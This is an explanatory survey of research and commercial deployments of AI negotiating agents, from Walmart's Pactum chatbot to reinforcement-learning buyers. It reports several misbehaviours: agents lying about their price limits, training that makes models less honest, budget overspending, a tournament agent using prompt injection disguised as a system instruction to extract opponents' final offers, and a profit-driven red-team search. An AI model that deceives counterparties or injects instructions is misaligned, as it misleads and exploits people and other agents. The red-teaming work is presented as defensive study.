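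More capable models made far fewer mistakes. The weakest third of the models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of deals, the middle third in 0.6% and the strongest third in none. Retailers made most of these mistakes, because they have to estimate uncertain sales to check a contract, while a manufacturer only has to compare the payment with its costs. A program outside the model can do both calculations, and the researchers recommend such a check whenever a firm uses a weaker model.

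### A supplier that knows the buyer is in a hurry

The retailer's private knowledge concerned its own business, but a party may gain more by learning about the other side. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a supplier's agent progressively better information about a purchaser. At the lowest level, the agent knew only its own cost. At the next, it got a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. It then got confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and at the highest level it also learned the purchaser's budget.

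The researchers ran all four levels with two sets of numbers. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's maximum price were 40 and 120 in the first set and 70 and 150 in the second, so the surplus was 80 both times. The agents had ten rounds to name the same price. The supplier's share was highest when it knew the purchaser's budget, at 56% with the first set (a price of about 85) and 68% with the second (about 124).

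With the second set, agreement collapsed at the level just below, where the supplier knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative supplier but did not know its budget. A plausible reason is that such a supplier has grounds to ask for a lot but cannot tell when it has asked for too much, whereas one that also knows the budget can ask for just under it.

The evidence for a collapse is thin. Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and agreement did not collapse at the same information level with the first set of numbers. If every negotiation had a 30% chance of failing whatever the supplier knew, all three runs would still fail in at least one of eight conditions about a fifth of the time. The published data also don't show which group of raw runs belongs to which condition. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more trials, but it isn't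 enough to conclude that moderate information gaps are generally the most dangerous.

### Misleading agents that gained nothing by it

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents traded groceries such as rice and bread. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained against a copy of itself. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price and ran 80 trials per model for each of four arrangements, 1,600 in all.

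An uninformed agent knows only a range for the other's limit. A buyer of rice, for example, might know that the seller's limit is between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars, while the seller knows the buyer's exact limit. Uninformed buyers got 58 to 70% of the surplus, depending on the model, and uninformed sellers got 62 to 68%. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, for instance by making a final offer just inside the other's limit. Nearly every trial ended in a deal.

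The offers explain much of why the uninformed agents finished ahead, even though they later conceded a lot. About two thirds of them opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5 to 7% of agents that knew the limit. Their ignorance worked like one of Schelling's commitments, since they could not soften an offer to fit a limit they did not know. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers than they did when both sides knew everything, and conceded more. The design may have helped the uninformed agents, because the range they were given provided a convenient extreme number to start from.

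Honesty does not explain why the informed agents were gentle. GPT-5.2, one of the five bargaining models, also judged the trials, including its own. It rated how truthful the informed agents were about their own limits, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at their own expense). Each model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. In one trial, in which neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus 4.7 agent selling a loaf of bread told the buyer, "I can't go below $2.30". Its limit was $1.32, and the loaf sold for $2.30.

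That lie may have helped the agent that told it, but misleading talk did not give informed agents the better deal. In another test with GPT-5.2, the agents saw only prices and exchanged no messages. The uninformed buyers' advantage fell by about half, so informed sellers did better without messages. The uninformed sellers' advantage barely changed.

The same judge rated uninformed agents as mildly credulous, with averages of 2.3 to 2.7 where 2 is neutral. This finding is less certain. A second judge, GLM 5.2, rated uninformed buyers slightly below neutral for three of the five models. When one of the researchers scored 20 trials by hand, GPT-5.2's ratings matched exactly only 27% of the time, and the human was stricter. Both judges rated informed agents as misleading. The price results are the most reliable because they do not depend on a judge.

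Misleading talk became more useful after training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for the share of the surplus it won. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the surplus, and trained sellers by 35 to 47%. With one of the two training methods, the average sale by a trained seller was priced above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Honesty scores fell by about a third of a point for buyers and by up to 0.7 for sellers, although the researchers had not rewarded lying.

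With one of the training methods, the buyers' gain depended on their messages and almost vanished when the researchers removed them. Without messages, sellers trained the same way kept their high prices but made far fewer sales. When they knew the buyer's limit, the share of trials ending in a deal dropped from 76% to 30%. Qwen3-8B had not shown the advantage of ignorance before training, and the researchers did not train a larger model. The informed side may stop wasting its advantage as developers train agents to bargain.

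### The same fairness rule, two estimates

Two agents can also fail to trade when neither lies and both want to be fair. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows how in a mathematical model. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth m_S to the buyer and promises to leave the buyer a share η of that value. The buyer's agent has its own estimate, m_B, and insists on a share σ. The seller's price is therefore (1 − η)m_S, the most the buyer's agent will pay is (1 − σ)m_B, and they can trade only if

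(1 − η)m_S ≤ (1 − σ)m_B

In the used bicycle example again, the seller would accept 40 dollars. Her agent estimates that the bicycle is worth 80 to the buyer, and his agent estimates 70. Both agents follow the rule that the buyer should keep 20% of the value. Her agent therefore asks for 64, but his will pay no more than 56, so there is no sale. Any price between 40 and 56 would leave her better off and satisfy his agent's rule. To reach a deal, she would have to let the buyer keep 30% of the value her agent estimates, which lowers her price to 56.

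Proof can help only if it settles the point in dispute. Xie distinguishes evidence about the seller's information from evidence about how her agent set the price. If the seller proves that her agent applied the 20% rule as promised, the buyer's agent still thinks the bicycle is worth 70 and refuses. If she instead produces a workshop receipt for new gears that persuades the buyer's agent the bicycle is worth 80, the most it will pay rises to 64 and the sale goes through.

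Proving that the seller's agent follows the rule helps when the buyer is worried about the seller's conduct. Suppose her agent asks only 52. The buyer has heard that such agents charge whatever they think they can get, so he has told his own agent to insist on keeping 40% of the value. His agent will therefore pay at most 42, and it rejects the offer. If her agent could prove that it is bound by the 20% rule, the buyer might feel safe insisting on only 20%. His agent could then pay up to 56, and they would trade at 52.

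In one of Xie's numerical cases, both sides make this change to their instructions. Without proof, the seller lets her agent charge any price, and the buyer demands 25%, the stricter of two possible shares. With proof, she binds her agent to the lower price and he accepts 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof, so she would pay for it herself. Xie reports no experiment, and the result depends on the values chosen for the case, including the assumption that a restrained price benefits future dealings five times as much when the buyer can verify the restraint.

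The same receipt for new gears can also serve only to raise the price. If the seller had been asking 50 all along, the buyer's agent would have accepted, since its ceiling was 56. When she shows the receipt, the ceiling rises to 64, and she raises her price to match. The bicycle is sold either way, but if it really is worth 80, the buyer now gains 16 dollars instead of 30. The receipt is genuine and the agent has followed its rule, but the only effect is to move 14 dollars from the buyer to the seller.

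Sellers will therefore provide too little of the proof that saves buyers from checking claims themselves, because sellers don't gain from those savings, and may provide too much of the proof that justifies a higher price. A marketplace that simply requires more proof could leave its buyers worse off, so it has to decide which claims sellers should prove.

### What to believe when lying is cheap

A buyer's agent will mostly hear unproven claims. Suppose a bread seller says she can't go below 2.30 dollars. Half of all sellers have that limit, and the other half would take 1.32. If every seller makes this claim, the chance that she is telling the truth stays at 50%. If a penalty for lying stops three quarters of the low-limit sellers from making it, the chance rises to 80%. The agent should judge the claim by how often a seller with a lower limit would make it, and it can infer very little about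 that from how sincere the wording sounds.

When lying carries no penalty, it is sensible for an agent to treat such a claim as an opening position and keep its earlier estimate. The uninformed agents in Used Car Salesbots did well by basing their opening offers on their own estimates, even though the judge thought them a little trusting. The same caution applies to claims about rival offers, such as the false quotes that agents gave suppliers in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market. An offer deserves more weight than a message because the seller has to honour a price that the agent accepts.

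A buyer that assumes every seller is bluffing will also lose some good deals, because some sellers state their true floor. In one trial, a GPT-5.2 agent selling bananas gave its true minimum, 1.20, and still got 1.55. Xie's model therefore treats a buyer's demand for a large share as insurance, which protects against overpaying but causes mistaken refusals. An outside option reduces the loss from these refusals. A buyer who can get the same loaf next door for 2.40 loses little by doubting a floor of 2.30, but one with no other supplier may lose the whole surplus.

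Repeated dealing can discourage lying even when nobody can prove the lie. In Xie's model, offering a price above the buyer's ceiling damages the seller's later sales even if the buyer refuses, as long as the buyer can identify the seller. A seller who expects many more sales therefore has a reason to avoid such offers, unless she can return under a new name. She also has no such reason in her last sale. A buyer's agent should therefore place more trust in a seller with a long record and much future business at stake, and little in one whose account could be new.

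The agent also has to be careful about what it reveals. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, truthfully disclosing a large budget cost buyers money. Telling a model to keep its budget secret did not reliably work, and neither did telling weaker models to stay within it. A principal can enforce the spending limit with a program that blocks any payment above it. Secrecy is harder to enforce because an agent that knows the true limit can always reveal it, so it may be safer to give the agent a lower figure and require it to ask before going higher.

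## People and small suppliers who face a company's agent alone

In the simulated markets, both sides had an agent, even if one was weaker. In the best documented commercial deployment, Walmart uses a chatbot from the software firm Pactum to negotiate with smaller suppliers, while a person at the supplier reads the offers and types the replies.

### How Walmart's chatbot worked

Large companies usually negotiate only with their main suppliers, the fifth or so who receive about 80% of the spending. The others, known as tail-end suppliers, get a standard contract they can only accept or reject. In *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a 2023 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the supply chain researchers Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity describe how Walmart and a few other buyers used chatbots to renegotiate these contracts.

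Before any talks, the buyer's staff choose which suppliers to approach and which trades they would accept. They might pay earlier in return for a discount, offer the supplier more business, or give 60 days' written notice instead of keeping the right to end the contract at will. The chatbot then takes over from the staff and presents the options to the supplier's representative, who can accept one or make a counteroffer.

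The article describes the early chatbot's results as deterministic, meaning that the software cannot produce a deal its owner did not foresee. The LLM buyers in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, overspent their budgets. Determinism also means that a supplier could not persuade the chatbot to exceed its limits, however good the argument.

Walmart first used automated negotiation to buy things it uses itself, such as shopping carts and office supplies, rather than goods it sells. In *Negotiating with a robot*, published by CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, negotiation researcher Tim Baarslag explains that purchasers do not bargain over such items every day. A failed negotiation over shopping carts would also do a supermarket little harm.

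### Who supplied the figures

After a first trial in Canada, Walmart extended the chatbot to other countries and to mid-sized suppliers. In 2023 a Walmart executive, Darren Carithers, told Bloomberg that the company had reached deals with 68% of suppliers since starting in 2021, according to Gizmodo. The average saving was 3%. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported from the same interview that talks that used to take weeks took days.

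Other accounts give larger savings. Van Hoek and Lacity put Walmart's average at 7 to 10%, and Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune (2021) that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8 to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. The figures may cover different contracts and baselines. They all seem to come from Walmart or Pactum, which both had reason to present the project as a success, so the 3% figure is safer to use. A 3% saving on a 50,000-dollar contract would cost the supplier 1,500 dollars if it all came from the price.

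Three out of four suppliers told Walmart in 2023 that they preferred the chatbot to a person, and Pactum now puts the figure at 85%. The more detailed figures are less reliable because the sources conflict. In van Hoek and Lacity's article, 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* cites a company press release that gives 83% as the share who found it easy to use.

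A small supplier also has reason to be polite when its largest customer asks its opinion of the customer's new system. And suppliers can like the process without getting good terms. In Project Deal, people rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's. A teaching case on Pactum from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions difficulty maintaining supplier relationships, which does not appear in the satisfaction figures.

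### What a later payment costs

Walmart uses the software to negotiate payment terms as well as discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Pactum reports that Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, improved its payment terms by 10%, which for a buyer normally means paying suppliers later.

Suppose a supplier delivers goods for 10,000 dollars and normally gets the money after 30 days. The chatbot offers 10,030 dollars if the supplier will wait 60 days. The supplier has wages to pay in the meantime and borrows at 12% a year. The extra wait costs it

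10,000 × 0.12 × 30/365 ≈ 99 dollars

so the higher price leaves it 69 dollars worse off. If the supplier sends such an invoice every month, it loses more than 800 dollars a year. The company, which can borrow at 5%, saves about 41 dollars in interest and pays 30 of them to the supplier. It gains only 11 dollars from a change that costs the supplier 69, and the other 58 are wasted because the party with the more expensive credit is now doing the borrowing.

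The opposite trade helps both sides. If the company pays on delivery in return for a 70-dollar discount, the supplier saves 99 dollars in interest and the company gives up 41 dollars in interest, so each comes out 29 dollars ahead. Van Hoek and Lacity report that some of Walmart's suppliers did get earlier payment, so the chatbot was not simply pushing costs onto them. But a supplier that gives up 3% to be paid 30 days sooner is in effect borrowing at about 37% a year, which makes sense only if it can't get cheaper credit.

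Time also matters during the talks, because the more patient side tends to get more of the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that the patience written into an agent's prompt need not match what delay costs its principal. A company can make its agent patient by changing a line of the prompt, which can give it an advantage over a supplier who is waiting for cash and can't choose to be patient.

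### Procurement agents in 2025 and 2026

Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone now use AI negotiators at scale to make binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Pactum, which sells AI negotiators, counts more than 50 large companies as customers, including Honeywell, the waste and water company SUEZ and the Korean retailer Coupang.

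The agents' authority varies. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk a person approves the final agreement, and Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used systems that can adjust terms only within set limits. Pactum's customers set the limits before launch, and Pactum promises in *Capture savings* that anything outside them goes to the buyer's own team. A single negotiation within the limits can still involve a good deal of money. According to Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously*, Honeywell saved 65,000 dollars in one negotiation without a human buyer.

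The same page gives average savings of 11% when suppliers compete for a purchase and 5.2% when there is only one. These are a vendor's figures for different purchases, but one would expect such a gap because a buyer with competing suppliers can turn to another.

Buyers can also keep a supplier from learning how strong its position is. In one of Maersk's tools, which van Hoek and Lacity describe, the supplier enters a price without seeing the company's target, and a red, amber or green light shows how competitive the price is. A supplier that has cut its price far more than it needed to sees the same green light as one that has just reached the target. Maersk uses the tool even where only one supplier is viable. If that supplier doesn't know it has no rivals, it may respond to a red light by accepting a lower price than it could have got.

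Shoppers have a similar problem with prices that a company's software sets. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describe a test in which volunteers shopped through the grocery service Instacart. The same dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket cost between $3.99 and $4.79, and each shopper saw only one price. Instacart described the price differences as limited, randomised tests and soon ended them.

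### People bargaining against LLM agents

In *Brave new procurement deals* (2025), Herold, Heller and colleagues tested how an LLM agent's instructions affect the person negotiating with it. They ran two laboratory experiments with business students and one online experiment with professional negotiators. The participants played suppliers, and a chatbot built on ChatGPT played the buyer.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be competitive, it won a larger discount and better payment terms, in less time, than when they told it to collaborate. Suppliers trusted the competitive chatbot less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. They also began to write more insistently and intimidatingly themselves, though they still gave it the better price. The lost goodwill will later hurt a company that needs the supplier again, but it may not hurt one that can easily find another.

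Without such instructions, an LLM may be a fairly soft opponent. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students at the University of Osaka bargained over how to divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, the second player made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. Each refusal reduced the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

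Two players who cared only about points would settle at once, with 84 for the first and 16 for the second. In the last stage, the first player could claim all 100 points. One stage earlier, he would accept 60, because waiting would reduce the value of those 100 points to 60. The second player would then keep 40, but the delay in reaching that stage would reduce their value to 16, so she should accept 16 at the start.

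GPT-5.4, whose prompt described the game, opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 cases. People offered each other 41.7 on average and offered the model 38.2. When they moved first, they earned 56.3 points against the model and 51.4 against other people. When they moved second, they earned slightly less against the model, 36.7 points compared with 38.0. Averaged over both roles, people earned almost two points more against GPT-5.4 than against each other, partly because of the model's counteroffers. In the plain version of the game, it refused 20 opening offers and each time proposed a split that would leave it with less, after the delay, than the offer it had refused.

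Other LLMs have also bargained softly. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), LLM agents made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, yet groups of them produced about as much total surplus as groups of people. A supplier can't rely on this softness, because a company can prompt its agent to bargain harder.

Over the whole experiment, the Osaka students accepted offers below 50 about equally often from people (85%) and from the model (86%). In the last five rounds, however, they were more likely to refuse a low offer from a person than from the model, and they reported less anger when bargaining with the model. Refusing a low offer is one of the few ways a weak party can punish a greedy one, and people seem to do it less against a machine.

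In a third version, the model's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted its low offers more often, 98% of the time, apparently because a refusal might now hurt someone. A company's agent always bargains for someone, so people may concede more to it than to a machine whose earnings go to no one. It is unclear whether they would worry as much about hurting a large retailer as they would about hurting a fellow student.

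People may also trust an algorithm's offers more than a person's. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), in which people moved their counteroffers less against an algorithm than against a person because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. Fu and colleagues also cite Chen and Huang (2026), who had human retailers buy from LLM suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people, but the LLM suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers. Talking with the supplier may have protected retailers when it was allowed.

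### Suppliers whom nobody used to call

Pactum argues that without its chatbot, small suppliers would realistically get no negotiation at all. The firm told Procurement Magazine that a large company's top 50 suppliers get attention and the other 10,000 mostly do not. A small supplier that wanted a longer notice period or faster payment had nobody to ask, but it can now make a counteroffer at any hour, in its own language, without travelling to a meeting or facing a professional buyer. Van Hoek and Lacity found that most tail-end suppliers welcomed the chance to negotiate with Walmart for the first time. Pactum's *5 Reasons Why Suppliers Prefer Negotiating with AI* (2026) reports that talks which once took weeks can close in minutes, and that the fastest closed in 87 seconds.

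People who bargain badly may also do better against a chatbot than against a skilled human buyer. A chatbot does not take advantage of a nervous voice, and if it follows a fixed script, it makes a first-time supplier the same opening offer as a veteran. GPT-5.4's nearly constant offer of 40 is a small example of such consistency.

But suppliers whom nobody called also had the advantage of not being asked for a discount. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, says that large companies did not bother to negotiate purchases below 50,000 dollars, so a start-up could bill one for 40,000 and expect it to pay without haggling (鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese report on an October 2026 podcast). Lio's agent will now haggle over such bills. At Walmart's average saving of 3%, that supplier would lose 1,200 dollars. Being paid 30 days earlier would be worth about 395 dollars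 to it if it borrowed at 12%, so it would also need something else, such as more orders, to make up the loss.

Whether a small supplier gains therefore depends on its old contract. A supplier stuck with bad standard terms can gain a lot from a chance to negotiate, while one whose favorable price had gone unchallenged mostly stands to lose. The published averages do not separate these two groups. Keil also thinks the buyer risks almost nothing, since even a mediocre agent is better than not negotiating. That low risk will probably lead more companies to try these agents. His customers start by having people confirm each step on purchases of 10,000 or 20,000 dollars, then let the agent handle larger sums alone as they come to trust it.

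### Help for the side without an agent

Suppliers could use agents of their own, but in the deployments described here a person still speaks for the supplier. Human Progress suggests that bots could soon negotiate for both sides. Individuals mostly use AI for advice. Jobseekers ask chatbots for scripts before they discuss pay, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. Advice may not be enough, since Yang and Nyarko, two Stanford researchers, cite a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

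Using an agent can itself put a negotiator at a disadvantage when the other side is human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In groups with both labelled and unlabelled players, those labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

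The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human. A small supplier that sends an agent to negotiate with a human buyer might therefore lose some of the benefit of the agent's skill. This prejudice may not arise when the other side is a company's chatbot, though the experiment did not test that.

An agent could help without taking either side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people, 344 in all, negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one condition, the first agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in private and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 87% of pairs, and participants in this condition were 0.74 points more satisfied with their final agreement on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed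 the price but added other terms that the pairs had hardly ever thought of.

A supplier that admits it is short of cash while the price is open invites a lower offer. Once the price is fixed, it can safely tell the mediator, which may find that the buyer would gladly pay early in return for something the supplier can easily provide. Yang and Nyarko's participants sold one domain once and were told that they were not competing for their bonuses. A supplier that renegotiates every year would need to be sure that what it told the mediator did not reach the buyer before the next round.

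## Contests and training that make agents bargain harder

A small supplier with its own agent still has to decide how to instruct it. In Project Deal, asking for aggressive bargaining made no measurable difference, but the participants gave their instructions in a short chat and never saw them tested. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote an agent's instructions, tested them and revised them after seeing the results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 180,098 negotiations that followed.

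### A tournament of written instructions

The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to experienced negotiators. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted an agent for a first round about the price of a used table. After seeing how their agents ranked, 197 of them entered the final round, which had three exercises. One was the sale of a used chair, where only the price was at stake. The others were a rental contract and an employment contract, where the parties could concede on one issue to gain on another. Every finalist met every other finalist twice in each exercise, once in each role.

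All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and every prompt began by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. The large differences in results therefore came from the entrants' instructions. In the chair sale, the weakest agent did $9.80 better than its outside option on average and the strongest did $49.13 better, with failed talks counted as zero. Each agent negotiated 392 times in this exercise, so luck explains little of that range. Instructions can evidently make a large difference when people test them and both sides use the same model.

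To find out what made the difference, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the instructions by hand and mostly agreed with the model.

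These scores measure what an entrant asked for, which may differ from how the agent behaved. Entrants also chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways too.

### Warm agents close more deals

In the table sale, the researchers estimate that an agent with instructions 50 points warmer than another's gains about 6 dollars more per negotiation when failed talks count as zero, but about 6 dollars less per completed sale. The warmer agent gives away more on price but makes up for it by closing more deals. The rental contract followed the same pattern. The warmer agent would earn about 226 points more overall, where the average was 1,900, but about 90 points less on each contract it signed.

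Dominance raised earnings less reliably. In the chair sale, agents with 50 more points of dominance earned about 4 dollars more per completed deal. In the table sale and the rental contract, the extra dominance made no significant difference to earnings.

Vaccaro and colleagues also blame dominance for failed talks, but on weaker evidence. In their main analysis, an agent's dominance had no significant effect on whether it reached a deal in any of the four exercises. When they added the other agent's traits, a dominant counterpart was associated with fewer deals only in the table sale. The evidence from extreme cases is clearer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it won little. Another entry, Therapist 2.0, was told to build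 rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well on deals, value and the other side's satisfaction.

The satisfaction ratings came from LLMs that took the counterpart's place after each negotiation. In a separate test, such ratings correlated only moderately with people's own (0.58). Fifty extra points of warmth raised the satisfaction ratings by roughly a quarter to half a point, on averages between 4.4 and 5.1. Among completed deals, the difference shrank to about 0.02 points. The ratings therefore mostly reflected whether a deal was reached, and are weak evidence on whether a pleasant manner makes a bad price easier to accept.

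Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations, so an entrant could not win on tone alone. The competition gave each agent a known outside option and had no repeat business. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A small supplier with one large customer is in roughly that position.

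### Tactics that work only on machines

The overall winner, NegoMate, was instructed to prepare for every negotiation by writing out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Negotiation teachers have recommended this for decades, but few people would do it thoroughly before each of nearly 400 negotiations. An agent that prepared this way and concealed its notes earned the most points in the contract exercises. Only one other agent left its counterparts more satisfied.

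Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, relied on prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. The agent sent its counterparts a message disguised as a system instruction, and they revealed their planned offers, including their final ones, which a human negotiator would have refused to do. It then held out for terms at least as good as those final offers. It ranked among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction.

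Newer models may also resist prompt injection. Huang, Payne and colleagues note in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that in Microsoft's earlier marketplace tests, it often worked on weaker models such as GPT-4o but almost never on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tournament's agents all ran on a model weaker than GPT-4o, so the success of Inject+Voss probably overstates the danger to a firm using a current model.

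### Training a buyer on its savings

Unlike written instructions, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model bargains many times, a formula scores each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in its higher-scoring attempts. *Used Car Salesbots* found that this made a small model greedier and less honest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, as a buyer and tracked how its tactics changed.

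The buyer practised on 802 real products. For a purchase at price P, with the buyer's budget B and the seller's cost C, its score was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

which is the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps. For the used bicycle, with a budget of 70 dollars and a cost of 40, a price of 55 scores 0.5 and a price of 46 scores 0.8. Talks that fail score zero. If the buyer offers more than its budget, the talks end at once with a score of −1. For some products the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, and there the best result was to walk away with zero. A program can compute all this from the recorded prices, so nobody has to judge the conversation. Nothing in the formula rewards honesty or penalises an angry seller.

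The buyer trained against a seller that was an untrained copy of the same model. A program intercepted any move in which the seller went below its cost. Otherwise the buyer might have learned to exploit this mistake, which would be of little use against a more reliable seller.

The buyer went through four phases of tactics in 60 rounds of training. It first opened close to its full budget but soon learned to open much lower. By about the twelfth round, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and its score stopped rising for several rounds. It then raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. From about the thirtieth round, it lowered its opening offers again, but kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90% of possible deals.

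For one product outside the training set, with a list price of 70 dollars and a budget of 56, the untrained model first offered 50 and then raised its offer to 56. The trained model offered 10, then 25, then 30, told the seller that 30 was its limit, and got the product for that price. Liu and colleagues correctly call this persuasion, but the model also made a false statement about its budget, and the reward gave it no reason to avoid doing so.

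Training raised the buyer's average score on 128 new products from 0.01 to 0.77. GPT-5.4, the best model without this training, scored 0.40 at its high reasoning setting. The share of negotiations in which the buyer exceeded its budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%, so the penalty trained the buyer to stay within budget, which written instructions had not reliably achieved in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

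The buyer's skill carried over only partly to a stronger opponent. It scored 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never met in training, while a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18. The researchers also gave sellers difficult personalities. The trained buyer scored 0.70 against a seller that begged for a better price, 0.50 against one that insulted it and 0.12 against one that refused nearly every offer. As a buyer against the same sellers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.38, 0.13 and almost zero. Refusing nearly every offer therefore protected sellers best against the trained buyer, and begging barely helped.

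### One seller and several buyers

Most of the same researchers then trained a seller that had to choose whom to bargain with. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one seller offers an item to several buyers, each with a private budget and a separate conversation that the others can't see. The seller can send only a limited number of messages in total, too few to finish every conversation, so each message to one buyer leaves fewer for the others.

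The bicycle seller, who would accept 40 dollars, might get opening offers of 50, 45 and 42 from three buyers who would pay up to 60, 55 and 90 respectively. The third buyer opens lowest but values the bicycle most. A seller who sends all her messages to the first buyer can get at most 60 dollars. If she first tests how each buyer responds to a high price, she may discover that the third will pay much more.

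Untrained models, including frontier ones, tended to fix on the highest bid so far instead of exploring the other buyers. A seller trained on the profit from each deal learned to name high prices early, probe several buyers and then concentrate on the most promising one. It earned substantially more than the frontier models, and it kept this advantage when buyers had unfamiliar bargaining styles or a different spread of budgets.

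Knowing something about a counterparty and profiting from it seem to be different skills in LLMs. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents infer what the other side wants but exploit it poorly, and in Used Car Salesbots, agents that knew the other side's exact limit got the smaller share. These weaknesses give a counterparty some protection, but it is unreliable because developers can train at least some of them away by rewarding profit directly.

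### Opponents built to find weaknesses

An opponent can also learn to exploit one particular agent without any change to the opponent's own model. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for instructions that earn an attacker the most against a fixed target. The search starts with a few prompts for the attacker and generates variations of each. Each variation plays several games against the target, and the search keeps the most profitable ones and repeats the process. Because it selects only on profit, the attacker needs no list of known tricks and nobody has to label its behaviour.

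In one of the four games, two players divided 100 points. Each had costs of 30, so a deal left a surplus of 40 between them, and without a deal both got zero. Before the search, the attacker earned 20 to 22 points, about half the surplus. Afterwards, it earned between 39 and 65, depending on the target:

| Target | Attacker's average profit before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 |
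| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 |

The surplus is 40 points, so any attacker's profit above that is a loss to the target. GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 points per game on average, though it could have ended with zero by refusing. A program enforcing the agent's limit would have prevented these losses, but the attacker could still have taken nearly all of the 40 points, which is roughly what happened to GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 result is uncertain because each figure is based on 20 games and its results varied widely.

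The attackers had learned to probe for weaknesses, set extreme starting points and make false commitments without being told to. Wang and colleagues then turned the damaging games into short rules for the target's prompt, which stopped most of the attacks they had seen. Opponents can run the search again against the improved agent, and they get plenty of practice if a firm deploys the same agent in thousands of negotiations.

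Huang and colleagues at Microsoft looked for arguments that no human tester would think of. They had a model draw on 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to bargaining, and invent about 30,000 sales tactics. A buyer's agent then used these on a seller with ten coffee beans, each worth 4 dollars to the seller and 8 to the buyer. Many tactics rested on absurd claims, such as a treaty that capped the price of coffee or a payment system mathematically unable to pay more.

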